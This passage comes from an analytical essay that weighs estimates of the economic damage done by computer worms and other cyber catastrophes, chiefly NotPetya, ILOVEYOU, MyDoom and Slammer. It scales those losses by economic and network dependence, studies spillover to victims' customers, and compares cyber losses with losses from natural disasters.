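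The bottom of the range is hard to believe. In its review of 2017, the Council on Foreign Relations cited the security company Cybereason's count of $1.2 billion across the companies that had reported losses by then. *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* lists six large victims whose reported losses add up to about $2.3 billion, from $870 million at the drug maker Merck to $129 million at the manufacturer Reckitt Benckiser. In *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer puts Merck's loss at nearly $2 billion, going by its insurance policies, and FedEx's at roughly $1 billion instead of $400 million. That would bring the total for the six companies to about $4 billion. He also puts the insurance industry's losses at nearly $3 billion, so a total of $3 billion would mean that insurers bore almost all the damage from an attack that reached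 65 countries.

The insured loss also gives a rough check on the White House's figure of $10 billion. The total damage was about $9 billion if insurance covered a third of it, and about $30 billion if insurance covered a tenth, as in the estimate from the dispute over CrowdStrike. Neither share is reliable for 2017, but together they suggest that $10 billion is more likely too low than too high.

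NotPetya's total also depends on whether it includes losses to its victims' customers. Roland (2020), in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, reported on a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of companies that bought from NotPetya's direct victims. If the White House estimate left out those customers' losses, adding them brings the total to $25 billion, or about $33 billion in 2025 dollars. That would put NotPetya above every figure for ILOVEYOU but at half the figures for SoBig and MyDoom. Nobody made a similar study of the email worms, so this correction raises only NotPetya's total.

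WannaCry is less important here because even the higher estimate of its cost is below NotPetya's. Johansmeyer estimates its cost at $4 billion, while Reuters (2017) reported a global cost of $8 billion two months after the outbreak.

### Inflation, and what counts as a worm

Adjusting for inflation by consumer prices instead of Johansmeyer's multipliers only reduces SoBig's loss from 5.6 times NotPetya's to about 5 times. He labels his figures as 2025 dollars, but his multipliers for most events fit 3 percent a year compounded to 2026. By consumer prices, SoBig's loss falls from $73 billion to $65 billion and ILOVEYOU's from $32 billion to $28 billion. NotPetya's stays at $13 billion because high inflation after 2020 brought the price rise since 2017 close to what he assumed.

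The record also changes little if we include the seven events in his dataset that were not worms. They are the Chernobyl virus, the Zeus banking Trojan, the CryptoLocker ransomware, the MOVEit thefts, the attacks on Change Healthcare and the software supplier CDK, and the CrowdStrike failure. Their combined loss is about $14 billion, less than 4 percent of his total. Only Chernobyl ever held the record, for one year, with a loss of $1 billion.

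Leaving them out does affect the count. Ten of his 24 events came after 2004, but only four of those were worms. He lists 13 worms in the six years from 1999 through 2004 and four in the next twenty. Yaha, Swen and Mimail might have missed his $800 million threshold if another firm had estimated their damage, but that would still leave ten in the earlier period. The fall in the number of costly worms is therefore better supported than any fall in the cost of the worst one.

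A stricter definition of a worm gives more support to the view that damage has grown. It excludes email worms, which caused most of the large losses before 2008, and leaves Morris, Code Red, Slammer, Sasser, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya, along with Nimda, which used email among other routes. Among these, the record in 2025 dollars rises from $4 billion with Code Red in 2001 to $14 billion with Conficker in 2008, and NotPetya comes within $1 billion of Conficker. Without adjusting for inflation, NotPetya sets a new record.

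It makes sense to look at this group separately because the cost of an email worm is largely its recipients' lost time, which is hard to measure. But the rise within this group depends on very few outbreaks, and Conficker's $9.1 billion is not well supported. Its four estimates are nearly identical, probably because most of them are copies. The rise from Code Red to NotPetya, about threefold, is more believable because Code Red's estimates are fairly close to each other and NotPetya's company losses alone nearly match Code Red's total after inflation.

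Worm damage has risen since 2004 if one removes the email worms or takes the high estimate for NotPetya. It has stayed level if one removes mi2g's figures and takes a low estimate for ILOVEYOU, and it has fallen steeply if one accepts Johansmeyer's selections. The rise before 2000 appears under all of these choices, but no later trend appears under all of them.

### Whether NotPetya was the costliest attack in history

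In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya and called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* repeated the claim the following month. It cited "billions of dollars" in damage across Europe, Asia and the United States, but gave no total and did not compare NotPetya with any earlier outbreak. Johansmeyer cites an August 2018 Wired article for the $10 billion estimate.

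He counters in the Irregular Warfare Initiative article that NotPetya was not even an above-average cyber catastrophe. He put its loss at $11.9 billion in 2023 dollars and said this was roughly 30 percent below the average for his events. It is 20 percent below the $14.8 billion average he published elsewhere. In the 2026 dataset, NotPetya ranks tenth of 24 and is about 12 percent below the average.

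The average is a poor basis for comparison here because a few very large figures pull it up. The median loss in the 2026 dataset is about $5 billion, so NotPetya cost more than twice as much as a typical event. Without the six mi2g figures, the average falls to $6.3 billion, and NotPetya cost double that. Johansmeyer accepts that NotPetya was the costliest single attack in more than a decade.

Both sides had reasons to prefer their own answer, though that does not make either of them wrong. The government was building a case for sanctions against Russia. Johansmeyer works in reinsurance, and he argued in the same article that exaggerated fears were holding back American military operations in cyberspace.

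On cost alone, the government's claim about NotPetya is possible but unproven. Before adjusting for inflation, it holds if mi2g's figures are far too high and ILOVEYOU cost $8.75 billion or less, and even then the only estimate for Storm Worm ties it with NotPetya. ILOVEYOU is Johansmeyer's best counterexample, since even its lowest estimate is slightly higher than NotPetya's cost after inflation. SoBig and MyDoom top his table but are weaker counterexamples, because they cost more than NotPetya only if mi2g's figures are roughly right.

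Cost estimates alone cannot show which worm was the most destructive. NotPetya made the data on infected machines unusable, while much of the estimated cost of the email worms was lost time. A worm that wipes a company's computers is more destructive in the ordinary sense than one that fills its inboxes, even if the second worm costs more in total.

### Counting machines instead of dollars

The number of infected computers provides a check on the dollar figures that does not depend on cost estimates. The Morris worm infected 1,000 to 6,000 machines. MyDoom infected about 500,000, by Network Associates' estimate. WannaCry disabled hundreds of thousands in more than 150 countries, according to a White House briefing in 2017, and NotPetya spread to about 200,000, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018). Much like the dollar figures, these counts rose sharply after 1988 but show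 no clear rise after 2004. They are rough, and the Council did not explain where its number came from.

The cost of a NotPetya infection also varied widely. Axios cited an estimate by the security company ESET that Ukraine suffered 80 percent of the damage. ESET was probably counting infections, because 80 percent can hardly be Ukraine's share of the dollar losses. Johansmeyer puts Ukraine's loss at $560 million, or 0.5 percent of its economic output, whereas 80 percent of the $10 billion total would be about 7 percent. If ESET was counting infections, about 160,000 machines in Ukraine cost an average of $3,500 each, and the 40,000 elsewhere cost an average of more than $200,000 each. These averages combine several uncertain numbers, but no plausible correction would close the gap between them.

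## Measuring dependence and scaling losses by it

The world economy roughly quadrupled in dollar terms between 1988 and 2017, and the internet grew from a research network into one that billions of people used. If growing dependence made worms more harmful, losses should have grown faster than the economy, because more activity would stop whenever computers failed. Raw totals can't test that. Scaled losses, which divide each loss by a measure of what was exposed, are a better test, but the answer changes with the measure.

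### Why counting machines is not enough

Computers differ enormously in how much activity stops when they fail, yet a family laptop and an airline's reservation server each count as one machine. Jacobson (2026) points out in *America's hidden national security vulnerability* that American airlines rely on centralized systems for tickets, crew schedules and ground operations to carry 2.5 to 3 million passengers a day. He thinks a return to paper would bring air travel to a halt. In 2025 an attack forced several European airports to process travelers by hand. Delta estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost it around $500 million.

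Dependence can also grow while the number of machines barely changes. According to *Fridge hacks and finance attacks flag AI insecurity*, a 2026 opinion article in The Jakarta Post, attackers shut down supermarket freezers across Europe overnight. Supermarkets had freezers long before they had networks, but once someone can switch the freezers off remotely, the food inside depends on the network too.

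Two companies with identical computers can depend on them to very different degrees, because one may find it easier to manage without them for a while. Rose and Chen (2020), who studied a hypothetical cyber attack on car manufacturing, list some ways to cope, such as backup data and equipment, substitutes for the failed parts, using less computing, and making up lost production afterwards. Most of these cost much less than running duplicate systems. A car plant can add weekend shifts after an outage, but an airline can't sell seats on flights that have already left.

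### The available stand-ins

Nobody publishes a long series that measures dependence itself, so researchers have to use related figures. The table gives the number of internet hosts, the number of internet users and world output for the years of the Morris worm, ILOVEYOU, MyDoom and NotPetya. Hosts are computers with their own internet address. The 1988 host count is GAO's, and the later ones come from a survey by the Internet Systems Consortium, a nonprofit. The user figures after 1988 are estimates by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The world output figures are the World Bank's, in each year's dollars.

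| Year | Internet hosts | Internet users | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 60,000 | about 0.5 million | $19 trillion |
| 2000 | 93 million | 410 million | $34 trillion |
| 2004 | 233 million | 910 million | $44 trillion |
| 2017 | 1.1 billion | 3.5 billion | $81 trillion |

The 1988 figure of half a million users is a guess that assumes the same ratio of users to hosts as in 1990, when the agency's series starts. There were then about 2.6 million users and some 300,000 hosts. By 2025 the agency estimated 6 billion users. The host count stayed near a billion from 2014 until the survey ended in 2019, partly because many devices now share one address, so it stopped tracking the network's growth, let alone dependence on it.

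The digital sector's share of output is also a poor measure of dependence. The *Cyber Risk Extended Report* collected estimates of the internet economy's share that range from 1.3 percent in Indonesia to 8.3 percent in the United Kingdom, with the United States at 4.7 percent. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis put the digital economy at 6.5 percent of American output in 2016 and 10 percent in 2022, though some of that rise came from a wider definition. These shares measure what digital companies produce. A supermarket counts as retail even if it cannot open its tills without a network connection, so the digital share can be small in an economy that would stop without computers.

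Use of cloud services, meaning computing that a firm rents over the internet, is a closer measure of dependence. Eurostat found that just under a fifth of EU firms with ten or more employees bought them in 2014, and 45 percent did in 2023. But a firm that rents only its email counts the same as one that runs its whole business on rented services, and the series starts a decade after MyDoom. Renting can also make a firm safer from worms if the provider fixes flaws sooner than the firm would have. All of these figures rose, so dependence very probably did too, but we can't work out from them by how much.

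### How hurricane researchers scale past losses

Hurricane researchers have a similar problem, since a storm that crossed empty beaches in 1926 would hit a city today. Their usual solution is normalization, which estimates what an old storm would cost if it struck now. In *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States*, Pielke, Gratz and colleagues (2008) multiplied each storm's loss by three ratios: the growth in prices, in real wealth per person, and in the population of the coastal counties it hit. A second version used the number of homes instead of population. The hurricane that struck Miami in 1926 cost about $105 million at the time. By their estimates, the same storm in 2005 would have cost $140 billion to $157 billion, compared with $81 billion for Hurricane Katrina.

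They found no long-term rise in normalized losses between 1900 and 2005, so raw losses grew because more people and property were in the storms' path. The Swiss Re Institute's *sigma No 1/2026* (2026) similarly attributes the fast growth of insured losses from smaller hazards mainly to building in risky areas. *Climate Change Presses On*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also reports no long-term increase in weather losses as a share of output. But the method has critics, and Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Christensen (2019) did find a rise when they converted hurricane losses into an equivalent area of total destruction. The choice of divisor therefore matters even for storms, where the data are much better than for worms.

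To find out whether worms became more dangerous, researchers also have to adjust for growth in what worms could damage, but worms differ from storms in three ways. Researchers can use a storm's track to decide which counties to count, but a worm's possible victims are whoever runs the software it exploits, and nobody kept a register of them. Worm writers also choose software because it is widely used, so exposure and hazard grow together, whereas what people build doesn't affect storms. Finally, a 1926 hurricane would be just as strong now, but modern mail filters would probably stop MyDoom, so estimating what an old worm would cost today means assuming that defenses never improved.

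It is safer to divide each loss by the size of the economy or the network in the same year. Dividing by the size of the economy also avoids the argument over how to adjust for inflation, because both numbers are in that year's dollars.

### The four worms, scaled

The next table scales a low and a high estimate of each loss by dependence. All the estimates were discussed earlier. Only NotPetya's high figure, the top of Welburn and Strong's range, is an absolute extreme.

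| Worm | Loss at the time | Loss per $1 million of world output | Loss per internet user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988), low | $10 million | $0.50 | about $20 |
| Morris, high | $97 million | $5 | about $190 |
| ILOVEYOU (2000), low | $8.75 billion | $260 | $21 |
| ILOVEYOU, high | $15 billion | $440 | $37 |
| MyDoom (2004), low | $4 billion | $90 | $4 |
| MyDoom, high | $38 billion | $860 | $42 |
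| NotPetya (2017), low | $10 billion | $120 | $3 |
| NotPetya, high | $57 billion | $700 | $16 |

The Morris worm reached between 2 and 10 percent of the internet, a larger share than any of the other three worms, but even by McAfee's total it caused a loss of only $5 per $1 million of world output. Twelve years later, ILOVEYOU cost at least 50 times as much relative to output.

The later trend in scaled losses depends on the estimates used, though less than the trend in raw losses does. With Johansmeyer's selections, the scaled loss rose from $440 for ILOVEYOU to about $940 for SoBig in 2003, then fell to $860 for MyDoom in 2004 and $120 for NotPetya. With Computer Economics' estimates for the email worms, it peaked at $260 in 2000. NotPetya is below the peak in both cases.

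After scaling by output, NotPetya would have had to cost about $21 billion to match the low figure for ILOVEYOU and $36 billion to match the high one. Including losses to its victims' customers brings NotPetya's total to $25 billion, enough to match the low figure, but nobody has counted those losses for ILOVEYOU. To match the high figure for MyDoom, NotPetya would have had to cost $70 billion, well above the top of its range. Scaling by output therefore makes it harder to argue that the worst worms kept getting worse after 2004.

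The loss per internet user was about $20 for the Morris worm and $21 to $37 for ILOVEYOU. This suggests that most of the rise in total losses between 1988 and 2000 came from the network having some 800 times as many users, rather than from each user depending on it more. The Morris figure could easily be wrong by a factor of several, since both the loss and the number of users are guesses. For NotPetya in 2017, the loss per user had fallen to about $3. Part of that fall is an artifact, because many of the people who came online after 2004 used phones, which NotPetya could not infect.

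Losses per infected machine, by contrast, rose. The top of the Harvard range for the Morris worm comes to under $1,700 per machine, while $10 billion spread over NotPetya's 200,000 machines comes to $50,000, about 15 times as much after inflation. Of the scaled measures, this is the best evidence that damage has grown with dependence. But some of the rise must come from what each program did and whom it hit, since NotPetya, unlike the Morris worm, destroyed data.

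### The activity that would stop

The proper divisor would be the activity that stops when computers fail, and none of these measures matches it exactly. World output includes a lot of work, such as subsistence farming, that would continue without computers, and internet users include people who would lose only entertainment.

That share of output was tiny in 1988 and has surely risen since 2000. Dividing losses by it would therefore make the Morris worm look larger and NotPetya look smaller, which would steepen the decline after 2004. It would also remove the effect in question, which is whether dependence raised the damage. A better test is whether losses rose relative to the whole economy as dependence grew. They did until at least 2000, and there is no good evidence that they did afterwards. But the scaled losses can't rule out that dependence kept raising the damage a worm could do,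 while defenses kept recent worms from spreading as far.

Measuring the activity that would stop means studying one sector at a time, as KPMG did for Britain's railways. According to Wired-GOV's *Government publishes independent study revealing cost of cyber attacks to UK economy*, KPMG estimated that a week's disruption would cost £1.8 billion. Most of that was lost output, at up to £1.4 billion, or about 2.8 percent of what the country produces in a week. IHS Markit modeled ransomware that closes major seaports around the world and found a 0.7 percent drop in global output in the severe case. That is about eight times the high estimate of MyDoom's damage as a share of global output, although the scenario also included a jump in commodity prices.

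The effect of one attack on national output has also been measured, though the attack was not a worm. In 2025 it stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Red Hot Cyber's *Can a cyber attack reduce a country's GDP?* (2025) reports official figures showing that British output shrank by 0.1 percent that September, largely because the shutdown took off 0.17 percentage points. Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* puts the total cost at £1.9 billion and the number of other organizations affected at more than 5,000.

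How large these losses look depends on the period. A loss of 0.17 percent of a month's output is about 0.014 percent of a year's, and 2.8 percent of a week's is about 0.05 percent of a year's. A severe stoppage can disappear in annual figures, especially if companies catch up later. Capital Economics' *The economic threat from cyberwarfare* argues that a few days of disruption would usually do little to output unless the attack set off a financial crisis. Nobody has combined such sector studies into an estimate for a whole economy, let alone one that goes back to 2000. In *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*, Baksy and Caratelli (2026) still described the consequences of rising cyber risk as "largely unexplored".

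### The comparison with natural disasters

Johansmeyer instead compares cyber losses with those from natural disasters. *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024) estimates that all cyber catastrophes since 1998 cost $310 billion, while natural disasters from 1998 to 2021 cost $4.3 trillion, nearly 14 times as much. Hurricane Ian cost around $100 billion, about 25 times as much as WannaCry, though it mostly hit Florida and the Carolinas. *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (2025) adds four new cyber catastrophes, which cost $8 billion to $10 billion in total over 2023 and 2024. Natural disasters cost $280 billion in 2023 and $318 billion in 2024.

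His explanation is that people can undo cyber damage quickly. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid left 230,000 people without electricity for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week, because crews had to replace over 22,000 poles and 5,000 transformers. He expects potential cyber losses to grow with the value of the activity that runs on networks, but he thinks easy repair limits how much damage a single event can do.

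Johansmeyer has also compared losses with national output. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, he uses a threshold from the insurance scholars Martin Eling, Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco, who consider a cyber loss significant at 0.2 to 2 percent of a country's output. Only SoBig and MyDoom passed it, at over 0.3 percent of American output, because he deliberately assigned their worldwide losses to the United States. Neither reaches 0.1 percent of world output. NotPetya may have passed the threshold in Ukraine, where its losses are usually put at 0.5 percent of output. Johansmeyer traced that figure to the finance minister, who offered it as his "boldest" assumption, and found no method behind it.

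He concludes that even the worst case was manageable. But a single program cost one country 0.5 percent of its output, while Swiss Re Institute estimates that natural disasters cost the world 0.25 percent of output in an average year. A bad hurricane, however, can cost a small country many times 0.5 percent.

The comparison has a more serious problem in his own data. The five worms he lists for 2003 cost $67 billion at the time, and the reinsurer Munich Re put that year's natural disaster losses at roughly $65 billion. If Johansmeyer's figures are right, worms cost about as much that year as all the world's natural disasters, and the "always" in his title is wrong. If mi2g exaggerated the figures, the title is easier to defend, but the steep decline he reports is harder to defend.

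He also updates the two kinds of loss differently. Hurricane Andrew cost about $27 billion in 1992, and he estimates that it would cost nearly $300 billion now. Consumer prices have little more than doubled since then, so most of that increase comes from the extra property in the storm's path. For worms he adjusts only for inflation. If MyDoom's $38 billion had grown in step with the number of internet users, it would come to about $250 billion today, even before inflation. Better defenses make that an unrealistic forecast, but he accepts the same kind of calculation for Andrew. Applying it to both would make the gap between worms and hurricanes much narrower.

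Some of the disaster totals also need checking. In a January 2026 talk, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, he gave natural disaster losses for 2024 as $635.8 billion. That is exactly twice $317.9 billion, which rounds to his figure from two months earlier, so he probably counted the losses twice. He also said that a year of natural disasters often costs more than all cyber catastrophes since 1998 combined, which he put at about $350 billion. By his other figures, neither 2023 nor 2024 exceeded that total.

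Critics could also object that the cyber total leaves out smaller attacks and those on single companies, such as the one on Jaguar Land Rover. *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK*, from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), puts the yearly cost of significant attacks on British businesses at £14.7 billion. That is more than Johansmeyer's four recent catastrophes cost the whole world over two years. The omission doesn't matter to readers interested only in worms, but it does if the comparison is meant to show that cyber attacks in general cause small losses. Johansmeyer does draw broad conclusions from the comparison. *Small and Unthreatening* (Johansmeyer, 2026) cites the limited and reversible losses from Yaha, WannaCry and NotPetya as a reason for armed forces to use cyber attacks more.

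Even with these corrections, the largest defensible figure for any worm is well below what natural disasters cost in an ordinary recent year. Swiss Re Institute puts the ten-year average at $280 billion, while the top of the range for NotPetya is about $75 billion in 2025 dollars. It is less clear whether a society could absorb $75 billion of stopped work as easily as $75 billion of broken buildings. Companies can often make up lost work within weeks, while rebuilding takes years. But natural disasters usually leave the rest of the world running and able to help. The OECD's *Examining the need for government supported financial protection* warns that a cyber catastrophe could hit a significant number of businesses, and those able to help might be using the same software.

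## How dependence turns infections into losses

Worm losses can stay level while dependence grows if later worms infect fewer machines. To see whether that happened, we can split a loss into the number of machines infected, the loss per infected machine, and the spillover loss to firms and people whose own machines the worm never infected. If we measure spillover in dollars per dollar of direct loss, the total is:

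total loss = machines infected × loss per infected machine × (1 + spillover ratio)

Suppose a worm infects 100,000 computers, each infection costs the owner $5,000, and outsiders lose $2 for every dollar the owners lose. The owners lose $500 million and outsiders lose $1 billion, for a total of $1.5 billion. Greater dependence raises the loss per machine, because more work stops when a computer fails, and it raises outsiders' losses per dollar the owners lose, because more outsiders are waiting for that work. It has less effect on the number of infections, which depends on how many connected computers share a weakness and how well their owners protect them. Because the number of infections is multiplied by the loss per machine, a tenfold drop in the first cancels a tenfold rise in the second.

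### ILOVEYOU, Slammer and NotPetya

These three worms caused losses in different ways. For ILOVEYOU and Slammer, the table's loss per machine is a published total ($8.75 billion and about $1 billion, respectively) divided by the machine count, so it includes spillover. For NotPetya, the figure is calculated from the losses and machine counts of two victims, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

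| Worm | Published machine counts | Loss per infected machine | Main effects on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | 500,000 to 47 million | $190 to $17,500 | Email outages |
| Slammer (2003) | 75,000 to 250,000 | $4,000 to $13,000 | Cash machines, flights and internet access |
| NotPetya (2017) | under 20,000 to 200,000 | $6,000 to $33,000 | Delayed shipping, parcels and medicines |

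The number of systems ILOVEYOU infected is uncertain by a factor of about 100. Four days after the outbreak, CERT/CC (2000), the emergency response center founded after the Morris worm, had received reports of more than 500,000 affected systems from some 650 sites. That figure is surely too low, because most victims did not report. Computerworld's *Love Letter Worm Rated Most Damaging Ever* carried an estimate of more than a million on the first morning. Nextgov's *Love bloomed amid bureacracy* (2000) gave 47 million, which would be about one in nine of the world's internet users at the time.

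American government agencies kept some record of their clean-up, and most lost little. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) reports that the Veterans Health Administration received 7 million copies of the email and spent about 240 hours recovering. The Department of Labor, one of the worse cases, used 2,800 hours of staff and contractor time, or about $140,000 at $50 an hour. NASA found at least 1,000 damaged files and could not recover all of them. If a typical infection cost a few hundred dollars, a total of $8.75 billion would require tens of millions of infections, or large losses among people who received the email but were not infected.

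ILOVEYOU showed how dependence can make a mild program dangerous. Parts of the Department of Health and Human Services lost email for up to six days. A department official told GAO that a disease outbreak in the same week would have compromised the health and stability of the nation.

Slammer infected far fewer machines, and most of the people it harmed did not own any of them. It spread in January 2003 among computers running a Microsoft database program. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they considered a lower bound. Among antivirus companies, F-Secure estimated up to 200,000 (Datamation, *Internet recovering from Slammer attack*) and McAfee estimated 250,000 (Knight 2003, *"Slammer" worm chokes the internet*). The worm did not alter files, but infected machines sent so much traffic that they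 clogged their owners' networks and parts of the internet.

The effects reached well beyond those networks. *Slammer* (Panko, 2003) collects press reports of them. Most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines stopped working, and some Continental Airlines flights were late because staff had to process transactions on paper. An emergency call center near Seattle that served at least 14 fire departments also had to work on paper. Most South Korean broadband customers lost their connections, although South Korea had only about 12 percent of the infected machines.

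Panko also explains why Slammer cost so much for the number of machines it infected. Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines, nearly five times the lower bound for Slammer, but its estimated cost was only about twice Slammer's. Most of the machines Code Red infected were web servers that their owners could do without for a while, while the database servers Slammer infected were much more likely to be handling orders, payments and records.

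The counts for NotPetya are the least reliable of the three. Microsoft detected fewer than 20,000 infected machines worldwide, over 70 percent of them in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. But NotPetya disabled more than 30,000 computers and 7,500 servers at Merck alone, according to Treasury & Risk's *Merck sues insurers for failing to cover losses in cyberattack* (2019). The Record's *Merck settles with insurers who denied $700 million NotPetya claim* puts the number above 40,000. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. Microsoft presumably counted only machines that were still reporting to it.

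The Council on Foreign Relations' count of 200,000 is doubtful too. With ESET's share for Ukraine, it leaves only 40,000 machines elsewhere, but Merck and Maersk together had almost 90,000. The average of more than $200,000 per machine outside Ukraine is therefore far too high. Maersk lost about $6,000 per machine it reinstalled, and Merck lost between $17,000 and $33,000 per infected machine, depending on which estimate of its loss is right. Adjusted for inflation, these losses are two to nine times the top Harvard figure for the Morris worm. The loss per machine rose, but probably by much less than the fifteenfold increase found by dividing $10 billion by 200,000.

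### NotPetya's victims

NotPetya reached foreign companies through their Ukrainian offices, which used a hacked accounting program to report taxes. From there it spread across the companies' global networks. At Merck it infected about 10,000 computers within 90 seconds, according to a New Jersey appeals court ruling described in Stibbe's *Reliance on war exclusion clause after cyberattack fails*.

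The next table gives loss estimates from two sources. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) is a study of supply chains by economists at the New York Fed and the Federal Reserve Board. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) reviews 103 of the largest cyber losses of the previous five years. A dash means there is no separate figure.

| Company | Crosignani and colleagues | Cyentia Institute | Disruption |
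|---|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | $1.3 billion | Manufacturing, research and sales stopped |
| FedEx (parcels) | $400 million | $1.0 billion | Delays continued six weeks later |
| Saint-Gobain (building materials) | – | $384 million | – |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | $300 million | Ten days to reinstall its systems |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | $188 million | Logistics disrupted; $84 million spent on restoring systems |
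| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | – | Production and shipping halted at several sites |
| Nuance (software) | $92 million | – | Hospitals lost a dictation service |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | – | Some sites without email for days |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | – | Limited, because its systems were not fully connected |

Maersk kept operating after it lost its computers in ports around the world and the phones and gates failed at its terminals in New York and New Jersey. Its volume fell by only 20 percent during the ten days of reinstallation because employees handled the rest by hand. Its loss was about 0.8 percent of annual revenue.

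Recovery took longer at FedEx's European subsidiary, TNT Express. Six weeks after the attack, customers were still waiting for parcels and invoices, and employees were still doing part of the work by hand.

A temporary employee at Merck said nothing got done for two weeks, according to Fierce Pharma's *Merck, insurers fight over $1.3B in damages from cyberattack*. The company reported $410 million in lost sales over 2017 and 2018 and $285 million in other expenses, a total of $695 million. That is close to the lowest estimate and about a third of Johansmeyer's. Since estimates for one listed company can differ threefold, a worldwide total is unlikely to be more precise.

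NotPetya also stopped Merck from producing enough Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the virus that can cause cervical cancer, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Merck borrowed 1.8 million doses, the entire American emergency supply, and took 18 months to replace them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said the loan did not affect the stockpile's ability to deliver medicine. No patient appears to have gone without the vaccine as a result, but the country had less in reserve than planned until Merck replaced the doses.

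### What NotPetya cost the victims' customers

Crosignani and colleagues studied how much NotPetya cost companies it never infected. They searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that the worm had hit, and found eight for which they also had data on trading partners. These are all the companies in the table except Saint-Gobain. Using a database of supply relationships, they identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight.

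They compared each customer with firms of similar size in the same country and industry that had no link to a victim, and checked how the gap in profits changed after June 2017. The two groups' profits had followed similar paths in the years before the attack. In their example, one American maker of medical equipment ships with Maersk and another ships with Evergreen, which had no Ukrainian subsidiary. Whether a shipping line had an office in Ukraine has little to do with how well its American customers run their businesses, so a gap that opens after the attack is probably an effect of it.

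The customers' yearly profits fell by 1.3 percent of their assets compared with the other firms, or about a quarter of a typical firm's profits, though the true drop could be close to zero or nearly twice as big. The loss depended on whether a customer could buy elsewhere. Profits fell by 2.9 percent of assets for customers with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The researchers found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' own customers, so the damage seems to have stopped one step down the chain.

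Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva estimate that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight victims reported. They kept the fourfold ratio when they published the paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics* (2023). The ratio is the best evidence that worms cause large spillover losses, but both figures in it have problems.

The $7.3 billion is much rougher than the estimate of lost profitability. The researchers write that they combined the 1.3 figure with the customers' average assets and profits. Their published averages give almost exactly $7.3 billion if one takes 1.3 percent of the customers' combined yearly profits, about $560 billion. But they had estimated a drop of 1.3 percent of assets, which would come to nearly $120 billion. That is implausibly large, probably because the estimate gives small customers the same weight as giants, which hold most of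 the assets. The researchers fairly call $7.3 billion conservative, but it is closer to an assumption than a measurement.

The $1.8 billion is probably too low, though. Cyentia Institute counts $3.5 billion for nine of NotPetya's victims, which would reduce the ratio to about two. The ratio also covers only the customers of eight large companies, so multiplying the White House's $10 billion by four would not give a reliable worldwide total.

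The $15 billion estimate of customers' losses comes from a 2020 press report, published before the researchers revised their paper in 2021. Adding the revised figure to the White House estimate gives about $17 billion (about $22 billion in 2025 dollars) instead of $25 billion. With that total, NotPetya no longer exceeds every estimate for ILOVEYOU, because Johansmeyer's is $28 billion.

Customers got through the disruption by using their cash and drawing on bank credit at higher interest rates, without cutting jobs or investment. Within six months, they found 13 to 15 percent more new suppliers in the victims' industries than similar firms did. In 2018 they were also more likely to stop buying from the victims permanently, although the outage had lasted only weeks.

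### Dependence without a worm

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows how much dependence can cost even without a worm. By Microsoft's count, the faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers, many more than NotPetya probably infected. Cyence's best estimate of the losses, $1.7 billion, works out to $200 per machine, and Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion works out to about $640. Both are far less than the thousands of dollars per machine that NotPetya cost Merck and Maersk. A crashed computer usually needed only a technician to remove one file and restart it, while NotPetya's victims had to rebuild their systems.

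Losses varied widely around this average, depending on who owned the computers. Delta's estimated loss of around $500 million would be nearly a third of Cyence's total, so either Delta bore a remarkable share of the world's loss or Cyence's figure is too low. Johansmeyer found the images of the outage "stunning" but saw no sign in them of serious economic loss.

Two attacks earlier that year each disrupted much of an industry through one supplier. Change Healthcare handles claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers, and CDK sells the software that many American car dealers use for sales and repairs. When attackers forced these companies to shut down their systems, the customers' computers still worked, but the customers could not bill or sell in the usual way. The attackers infected very few organizations, but the spillover ratio in the formula was high.

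Johansmeyer puts the loss from each attack at about $2 billion. He had limited public data on CDK and checked it against what insurers told him. His figure for Change Healthcare is probably too low, because its owner, UnitedHealth, reported about $3 billion in costs from the attack in its 2024 results, and that excludes losses to doctors and pharmacies. Most claims were eventually paid, so much of their loss came from delay, but a small practice can run out of cash while it waits.

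Renting computing from large providers creates the same kind of dependence. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *The drivers of cyber risk*, studied more than 100,000 cyber incidents and found that those hitting several firms at once cost more. Firms in industries that used more cloud services had lower losses, especially from small incidents. The researchers still expect reliance on the cloud to make extreme losses more likely, because a failure at one large provider would affect all its customers at once. They cite an estimate by Lloyd's that an outage of three to six days at one of the three largest providers in the United States would cost $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, about as much as NotPetya. Dependence could therefore cause a loss on that scale without a worm, although no supplier failure so far has come close.

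### Why the peak did not keep rising

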